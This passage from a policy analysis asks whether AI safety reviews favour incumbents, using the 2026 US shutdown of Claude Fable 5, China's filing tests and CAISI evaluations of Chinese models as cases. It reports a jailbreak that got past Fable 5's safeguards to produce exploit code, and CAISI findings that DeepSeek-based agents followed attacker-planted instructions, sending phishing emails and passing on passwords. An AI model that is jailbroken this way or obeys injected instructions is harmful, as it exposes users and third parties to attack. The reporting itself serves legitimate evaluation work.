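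None of this keeps a competitor off the market, because companies that haven't signed have no obligations. The more immediate danger is lenient auditing, since each company hires its own auditor, much as bond issuers hire credit-rating agencies, and could look for one that is easy to please. In a Cato Institute blog post, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but noted that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

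The effect on competitors could change if the government made the commitment binding, which Open Magazine says the White House was considering. By then, the six companies will have written their own minimum standards. If a law required every developer to meet similar standards, the six would already comply, while other developers would have to catch up. An entrant might also struggle to find an experienced auditor if the few available were busy with the six.

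### Does the evidence amount to capture?

Carpenter and Moss's standard requires an account of the public interest that someone could show to be wrong. The order's purpose suggests an account in which the government should examine every model above a certain level of cyber capability, whoever made it, and only for as long as it takes to find serious dangers. Outsiders can't check most of this while the threshold is classified and the length of each review is unknown. They can tell, though, that leaving out open-weight models would conflict with this account once one of those models crossed the threshold.

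The next requirement is a shift in policy towards the industry or some of its members. The private briefing favoured the invited companies, though it isn't clear by how much. The reviews that Curi describes all involved incumbents, so there is no evidence yet that entrants wait longer. There is better evidence of a shift towards leniency. The administration replaced a planned mandatory 90-day review with a voluntary 30-day one and reportedly left out open-weight models. Both decisions suited large companies, but they also had a plausible public purpose, since officials were worried about losing ground to China.

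As for action and intent, large companies lobbied for open models. They signed the July letter, and Nvidia's chief executive met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before the briefing, according to Axios. A favourable decision after lobbying is consistent with corrosive capture but does not prove it, because the administration might have made the same decision anyway.

The case that incumbents used the review to shut out rivals is even weaker. No public document shows that a developer asked the government to keep the framework secret or to leave a competitor out of the briefing. Some influential officials also seem to want to protect competition. Curi describes David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, another vice chair of the task force, as wary that new regulation could reduce competition among frontier companies.

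Protect Democracy's lawsuit could reveal which companies took part and on what terms. That would help settle the dispute over smaller companies and show whether the rules differ for them. But the group kept its request narrow so the agencies could answer quickly, and it didn't ask for their correspondence with developers. Even if it wins, the public may not learn who asked for which terms.

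## What does the 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 show?

Reporters have learned much more about the decision that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 than about who shaped the review framework. The day before the government acted, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about a weakness in the model's safeguards. Amazon also develops AI models, so a competitor's report may have stopped sales of the model.

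### From release to return

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Amazon's researchers soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Jassy mentioned the weakness to White House officials and then to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies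 also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing the models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

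On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks wrote the next day that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the government issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. But nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so Anthropic could have complied in that time only by withdrawing the model.

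An unnamed White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Politico, as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The remark is consistent with Anthropic's account of a 90-minute deadline, because the order arrived nearly three hours after that deadline passed.

### Amazon as investor, seller and competitor

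Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Fortune (2026) put its investment at about $8 billion, with up to $25 billion more committed, while Herrera and Nolan put it at $13 billion or more. The difference matches the $5 billion Amazon put into a May funding round, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. AllMind also quotes Amazon's second-quarter 2026 report, in which the company raised the value of its Anthropic holding by about $50.5 billion. If the shutdown had erased 1 per cent of that gain, Amazon would have lost about $505 million.

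Amazon's cloud business also sells access to Anthropic's models, so it could not earn anything from Fable 5 while the model was unavailable. And Amazon was one of the first members of Project Glasswing, whose members lost access to Mythos 5.

However, Amazon also develops its own models, including the Nova family, and would keep all the revenue from a customer who switched from Fable 5 to Nova instead of sharing it with Anthropic. But a customer who wanted the most capable model would more likely have gone to OpenAI or Google.

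### Did the government ask for Amazon's opinion?

*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report by Cai and Haslett (2026), cited a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to an administration request for feedback. Five days later, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had raised the weakness himself, on a call scheduled to discuss something else. White House officials then encouraged him to tell Bessent. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

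Both versions could be true if "a request for feedback" means that officials encouraged Jassy to call Bessent. The phrase could also mean that they had asked Amazon to test the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, found it unclear whether the tests were Amazon's idea.

People close to Amazon had a reason to mention a request, because it would make the company look less like an informer. A request would also weaken the case that Amazon set out to cause the restriction, though a company can still give a self-serving answer to a genuine request.

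### Was the security response justified?

Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's method didn't give attackers anything they couldn't easily get elsewhere, which weakens the security case for the order. Several less capable models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code demonstrating the exploit. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing unit, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

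Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but some outsiders reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic gave her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 100 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes their argument that models like Fable 5 are good, but not uniquely so, at finding flaws.

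The letter's many signatures make it look like stronger evidence about Amazon's finding than it is. Moussouris wrote that professionals would stake their reputations on the view that, "whatever the paper says", it didn't justify weakening their defences. The signatories were partly defending a tool they wanted for their work, and many may not have seen the report.

Despite the argument that other models could do the same, officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Politico. Even if the first results were harmless, someone might have extended the method to reach the model's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says it had set the safeguards to block many harmless requests too, so that a small gap would expose only harmless work. Outsiders can't judge who was right without the NSA's assessment, which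 is not public.

The order itself raises another doubt, because it left Americans free to use the model even though criminals trying to get past the safeguards could be American too. A ban on foreign nationals makes more sense if the government feared espionage. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned this in their conversations about the controls. If the suspicion was well founded, it would justify the order better than Amazon's report does, but officials haven't published any evidence for it.

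### Was Amazon acting as a rival?

Amazon's reported conduct differs from what a company trying to damage a competitor would probably do, which is to go to the government first, complain about that competitor alone and ask for a restriction. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon told Anthropic first, and that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. None of the reports describes him asking for export controls. Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations, and later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

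Much of this account comes from people close to Amazon. Jassy's concern about all frontier models could also have been self-interested, because restrictions on the most capable models might help a company with less advanced models. But Amazon would have needed large gains from Nova to offset even a small fall in the value of its Anthropic shares. Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response, although Herrera and Nolan thought he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration.

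Axios didn't name the five or more other companies that called or report what they had asked for, which is a bigger gap in the record. The theory that rivals caused the shutdown would be weaker if these companies were banks that feared attacks on their systems, and would deserve much more attention if they included developers with competing models.

### Was the administration punishing Anthropic?

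Anthropic and the Trump administration had been fighting for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March it labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

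The government and Anthropic also quarrelled over who could use Mythos. The government approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off its access when the government asked, according to a source close to the company. Officials had threatened export controls about two weeks before they imposed them. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that the NSA was already pushing for controls before Fable 5 came out.

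Officials were angry. One told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic a chance, and that the company then "screwed us". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about the administration's motive. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or came from extreme hawkishness about national security. Sacks and a White House official denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

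That dispute could explain why the order was so harsh, but it doesn't explain the timing. Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and a source close to the company said officials didn't object. An administration looking for an excuse to hurt Anthropic could have acted then. The quarrel over access to Mythos fits the timing better, but it was about security, and it may have led officials to distrust Anthropic's assurances when Amazon's report arrived.

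### The comparison with GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which they would have had no reason to do if they had wanted to hurt only Anthropic.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | A binding order | A request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Warning | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | About a month of previews and meetings |
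| Access during the restriction | Nobody at first; some US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Open to everyone | Fable 5 again on 1 July | 9 July |

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a source who said they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. This explanation is more convincing because an official had said just after the Fable shutdown that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. GPT-5.6, the next such model from a leading American developer, did go through the administration.

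OpenAI still got gentler treatment. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the company had shown officials the model in advance but hadn't expected to need their approval for each early customer. CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reports that when the company announced a general release, a White House official denied having approved it and said that "no such permission is required or granted".

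Roytburg and Nolan (2026) note in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The difference may reflect favouritism, but it's also easier to make a polite request before a launch than after one, and OpenAI agreed to what officials asked. We don't know what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused.

Judging by the dates, OpenAI also gained little. If the government had not been involved, and Fable 5 had stayed on sale and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, Anthropic would have had a model of this class on general sale for 17 days before OpenAI did. It actually had 11 days alone, three in June and eight in July, so the two restrictions together shortened its lead by six days. GPT-5.6 was never available to everyone while Fable 5 was not.

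The comparison therefore weakens the theory of a targeted attack, especially the version in which the government wanted to help OpenAI. Officials may still have treated Anthropic more harshly because they disliked the company.

### Improvisation without a procedure

Improvised policymaking may explain why a disputed finding led to the loss of a whole product. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes a month of "zigs and zags" in policy. Trump delayed Executive Order 14409 because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, then signed a weaker version. Ten days later, before officials had worked out the review framework, the Commerce Department effectively removed a model from sale.

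The order was hasty and relied on whatever legal power was at hand, as improvised decisions tend to do. Anthropic (2026) said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order gave no details of the security concern. The Atlantic Council article argues that export controls were a poor fit because they normally target particular uses, such as developing a weapon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

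Quartz (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Trump personally authorised the restriction, so it was not the work of a single overzealous official.

If officials improvised, any of the other explanations could also be true. Officials without a procedure can overreact to a real danger, trust a complaint too readily or act on a grudge. Records of the Friday morning White House meeting could show whether officials considered a narrower step, such as allowing a week to fix the weakness.

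### Did customers move to competitors?

There is no good evidence that many customers left Anthropic. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion in July, according to AllMind and Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. This 38 per cent increase makes a mass departure unlikely. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models remained available throughout.

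Sales might still have grown faster without the shutdown. Analyzing Anthropic's share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. That quarter began on the day Fable 5 returned, so the shutdown could have slowed growth only through customers who had already left or lost confidence.

Some customers may also have disliked the model that came back. The new classifier blocked more harmless requests, and users complained about restrictions on coding and biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

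Anthropic's prospectus warned that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list possible risks in prospectuses whether or not those risks have already harmed them. Records from the cloud companies that sell several developers' models would be better evidence, because they could show what Fable 5's users bought while it was unavailable.

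### Who writes the rules for the next case

After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposed scale scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

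If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same work. A published scale might therefore have prevented the shutdown. Anthropic invited other developers to join, but large companies are writing the first version, and governments may use it to decide when to intervene. Anthropic also offered to provide the government with staff, computing power, and tests and tools that officials could apply "across the field". This would help short-staffed testers, but such help can also make an incumbent's methods the standard for everyone else.

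DeepLearning.AI warned in an article that government intervention could lead to regulatory capture, with only a few models getting through. It also disclosed that its co-founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

### The senators' questions

Five Democratic senators, including Warner, wrote to the administration on 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They said officials might have been responding to real dangers but criticised the process as opaque and unpredictable. They also noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the shutdown. The rise reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show where Anthropic's customers went.

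The senators asked for answers to nine questions within 30 days. They asked what standards and legal powers the government relied on, how a company could challenge a restriction, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked what authority officials have to demand changes to a model under threat of a penalty. No reply appears to be public.

None of the nine questions was about Amazon or the other callers, so even complete answers might explain much about the government's procedure without showing whether a competitor had tried to influence it.

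### Does the case meet the standard for capture?

Carpenter and Moss first require an account of the public interest that evidence could contradict. One such account is that the government should withdraw a model only if a weakness gives attackers substantial help they can't get from models still on sale, and should treat equally capable models alike. The shutdown probably didn't meet the first requirement, unless the NSA's assessment contains something that Anthropic's tests missed. The limit on GPT-5.6 suggests that officials came closer to treating equally capable models alike.

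The shutdown shows little sign of regulation shifting towards the interests of the industry or some of its members. Amazon had billions of dollars at risk in Anthropic, and OpenAI soon faced a restriction of its own. Chinese developers may have gained, but nobody has suggested they arranged the shutdown.

Anthropic and the administration both trace the order to a report by Amazon's researchers, so it is fair to conclude that a competitor's report led to it. The NSA had already pushed for controls, however, so the report may have been only the final trigger. Showing that Amazon made the report to slow Anthropic would require evidence of intent, such as an internal message about harming Anthropic or notes of a call in which Jassy asked for the model's removal. No such evidence is public, and what reporters know about Jassy's conduct mostly points the other way. Even if such evidence emerged,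 it would establish a single case rather than a pattern.

In the telephone case, AT&T's internal reports became public because Litton, a competitor, sued it. Anthropic has much less reason to sue Amazon, which owns billions of dollars of Anthropic's shares and sells its models.

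## Do national reviews hold back foreign developers?

The Commerce Department's June order stopped an American company from serving foreigners. Governments more often restrict foreign companies in their own market, which can benefit domestic developers even if they never asked for the restrictions. A government may have good reason to fear spying or sabotage, but it may also want to control what people read or build up a national industry. A useful check is whether domestic developers must pass the same test.

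### China's filing system

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In practice, this is an approval requirement, because the service can't open until officials accept the filing. Companies that use AI only internally are exempt.

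The company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which checks its documents, tests the model and passes the case to Beijing. A technical document from February 2024 sets out how the company should test the model before applying. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The limit on the second set prevents a model from passing by refusing all questions about China.

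Eight of the 31 risks concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Others, including discrimination and breaches of privacy, are also concerns in Europe. Political control of speech is thus an open purpose of the review, alongside aims that most governments share.

Chinese developers face the same test, and it delays them too. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked its peers what to change, and passed after months. Even so, the regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025.

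No model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic is known to be among them. None of the three companies is known to have applied, so this doesn't show that Chinese officials rejected one. OpenAI blocked access from China to its developer tools in July 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025. A foreign developer would have to train its model to meet Beijing's political requirements, which would cause it trouble at home, and comply with Chinese rules on foreign investment and data. The 2024 document closes another way in by telling companies that build on someone else's model to use one that has already completed the filing. A Chinese start-up therefore has a strong reason to choose a Chinese model, whether or not the regulator meant to help Chinese developers.

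Apple's experience is the best evidence of how the system treats a foreign company that does want to enter. Apple launched Apple Intelligence on American iPhones in October 2024. The next month, a senior Chinese internet official told the Financial Times that foreign companies would face a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local partners. Apple chose Alibaba, whose chairman confirmed the partnership in February 2025. In June, more than seven months after the American launch, the Financial Times reported that the regulator was still holding up the application.

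Alibaba's chatbot had been open to the Chinese public since September 2023, so the model's political answers are unlikely to be the main reason for Apple's wait for Chinese approval. The Financial Times attributed the delay to the trade dispute between China and the United States. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that White House and congressional officials were also examining Apple's deal with Alibaba because they feared it would strengthen a Chinese AI company.

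### Which law delayed launches in Europe?

American companies have often released AI products later in the European Union than at home. They mostly blamed laws other than the AI Act, or did not blame any law, though many people blame the Act.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy law |
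| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None named |

Google postponed Bard's EU launch after the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, said it hadn't received enough information about the product. Meta paused its European plans in June 2024, when the same regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The following month, Meta also withheld its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

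Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with theirs. It said complying might weaken its users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that the decision was practically an admission that Apple's AI would disable competition.

Europeans who set their Macs to American English could use Apple Intelligence from October 2024, five months before it came to iPhones in Europe. The Act's special duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. The comparison is rough, but the technology and the customers were much the same, so a general fear of European AI rules can't explain the delay. Language may explain some of it, since Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish worldwide only in spring 2025.

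The AI Act is a poor explanation for any of the four delays. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, after all four products had reached Europe, and they don't require developers to get government approval before release. Companies may still have chosen to wait in anticipation of those duties.

European developers must obey the same privacy law. Mistral, the French developer, has no social network full of users' posts to train on, so it avoids the dispute that delayed Meta. The Digital Markets Act is less even in its effects. By mid-2024 the European Commission had designated seven "gatekeepers", six owned by American groups and the other China's ByteDance. The thresholds depend on turnover or market value and on numbers of users, not nationality, but no European AI developer was big enough to meet them. A critic can reasonably suspect that the act is industrial policy.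 There is less reason to suspect this of the AI Act, because Mistral and dozens of other European companies signed a letter in July 2025 asking the EU to suspend parts of it for two years.

Privacy regulators have acted against both Chinese and American companies. In January 2025, Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company argued that European law didn't apply to it. The same regulator had forced OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in 2023.

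### American measures against Chinese models

The United States has no approval process for foreign models. It mainly restricts what the government itself may use. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security has since ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The department issued it under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, following a recommendation from a federal security council. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not apply to national security systems.

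Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, noted in October that the ban became public a couple of days after DeepSeek released a new model. The order is dated 24 July, so it does not look like an attempt to spoil the launch.

EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that the government's stated reason was the risk to sensitive information. This is a good reason to keep officials from typing secrets into an app that stores them in China. It is weaker for an American company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own servers, because the data can stay there. The model might still contain hidden behaviour or follow an attacker's instructions too easily, but a test could examine at least part of that risk. The order excludes the developer rather than relying on such a test, so a safer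 DeepSeek model would still need an exception.

American developers don't face this rule, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that the government can also label a domestic company a supply chain risk. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants to go further. He explained in the committee's press release *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) that his No Adversarial AI Act would ban all models from "foreign adversary" countries on federal systems. The bill had not become law as of October.

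Private companies remained free to use Chinese models. Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, relayed a July Axios report that parts of the administration had tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models and were trying again after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Zhang writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, whose experts predicted that a ban would expose American weakness without stopping China's progress. Remler (2026), an American analyst, argued in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their security risks would serve American interests.

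### What CAISI tested

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models, as the president directed in his AI Action Plan. These evaluations are the closest thing in the American system to a safety review of a foreign developer.

| Published | Chinese model | US models compared |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
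| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Not named |

The first evaluation covered 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. The most serious results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concern security. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow instructions planted by an attacker, and in simulations some of them sent phishing emails or passed on passwords. These results would matter to a business deciding whether to let a model read its email, regardless of its view of China.

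CAISI also measured how often models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as American ones. In CAISI's later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model went along with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. That difference is what one would expect if Moonshot had trained the model to pass Beijing's review, though it isn't proof. Answers that help a Chinese developer win approval at home can therefore count against it in an American evaluation.

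For DeepSeek V4, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Abilities appear on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14 times, as good. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

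V4 matches American models only two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures. DeepSeek's results differ from CAISI's mainly because the tests were different. V4 came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on a public programming benchmark, but on CAISI's unpublished one, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so the result on the unpublished test deserves more weight. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. However, DeepSeek can't check CAISI's test because it is unpublished.

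CAISI also reported results that were inconvenient for American companies, which an agency bent on promoting domestic products could easily have left out. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model close enough in ability and price to compare.

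The Kimi K3 assessment came a week after the model's launch and covered only hacking. Britain's testers took part, which makes simple national bias less likely. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The American models averaged 76 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample, Kimi K3's result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, far below the best models' rate of nearly half.

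The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also describes a simulated attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. The American models ran without their safeguards, as they often do in CAISI's tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much their public versions would help a criminal. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

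None of these evaluations delayed a release. Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026) confirms that it did so on that date, four days after the assessment. American and Chinese models undergo the same tests but get unequal publicity. CAISI publishes separate reports on the Chinese models but rarely on the American models it examines before release. A buyer can therefore look up how easily DeepSeek's agents follow an attacker's instructions, but usually has to rely on American developers' own accounts of their models' weaknesses.

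### How officials used the results

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the first evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". After the Kimi K3 assessment, he posted that America still led because it had the greatest innovators. His department oversees CAISI, so the same organisation tested the products and promoted the American ones. The jailbreaking figures support a security warning. A lower score in mathematics doesn't make a model dangerous, and using it to steer customers towards American products is industrial policy.

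Legislators drew nearly the opposite lesson. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee reported that Chinese models could no longer be presumed to be safely six months behind in cyber security. They cited the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. An unnamed American frontier developer had said that this model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That developer was a competitor with an interest in the answer. NIST had separately found the model to be the most capable open-weight one at hacking, which supports part of the claim but does not confirm the comparison with Mythos Preview.

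Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what Americans may sell to the company but doesn't restrict what they may download from it. CAISI had also assessed an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, against past American and Chinese models.

The committees could point to an attack in late September and early October, when someone broke into several of South Korea's largest financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But a ban on buying DeepSeek's products wouldn't have stopped an attacker who could download the weights from anywhere. Such a ban protects an agency only against faults in the models the agency itself uses.

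Much of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) concerns commerce. The committees blamed low prices, easy customisation and good performance for the spread of Chinese models in American companies, and headed their first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative". The report says they also examined whether American strategy left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. They investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. The companies used Chinese models for jobs such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

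The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If officials publicise faults to win customers, they have less reason to look for the same faults in American models. Subsidy is a more open way to promote American models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans asked the president to back low-cost American models on grounds of economic security.

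### What trade law would ask

Article 2 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade already provides a test for whether a safety review mistreats foreign developers. It covers compulsory product rules, which must treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products and restrict trade no more than a legitimate aim requires. National security counts as a legitimate aim.

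Article 5 covers conformity assessment, the checking of products against a rule or standard. A government must:

- give foreign suppliers access on terms no less favourable than domestic suppliers get in a comparable situation
- be no stricter than it needs to be to have adequate confidence in the product
- finish "as expeditiously as possible" and not put foreign products further back in the queue
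- publish the normal processing time, or tell an applicant the expected time on request
- tell applicants promptly what is missing from their documents and offer a way to complain

These duties would address much of what critics fear from an AI review. China's 2023 measures set no deadline for a decision on a new AI service. If the rules applied, Apple could have asked how long the review would take, and the US government could have challenged a refusal to answer, since only governments can bring WTO cases.

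A WTO panel ruled against regulatory delay in 2006, under a parallel agreement on food safety. It found that the European Union had unduly delayed 24 of 27 applications for genetically modified products during a general halt on approvals between 1999 and 2003. The panel accepted that a government may take the time it reasonably needs to check for danger, but it objected to delay without justification. A foreign developer stuck in an AI review would also have to show that the delay was unjustified.

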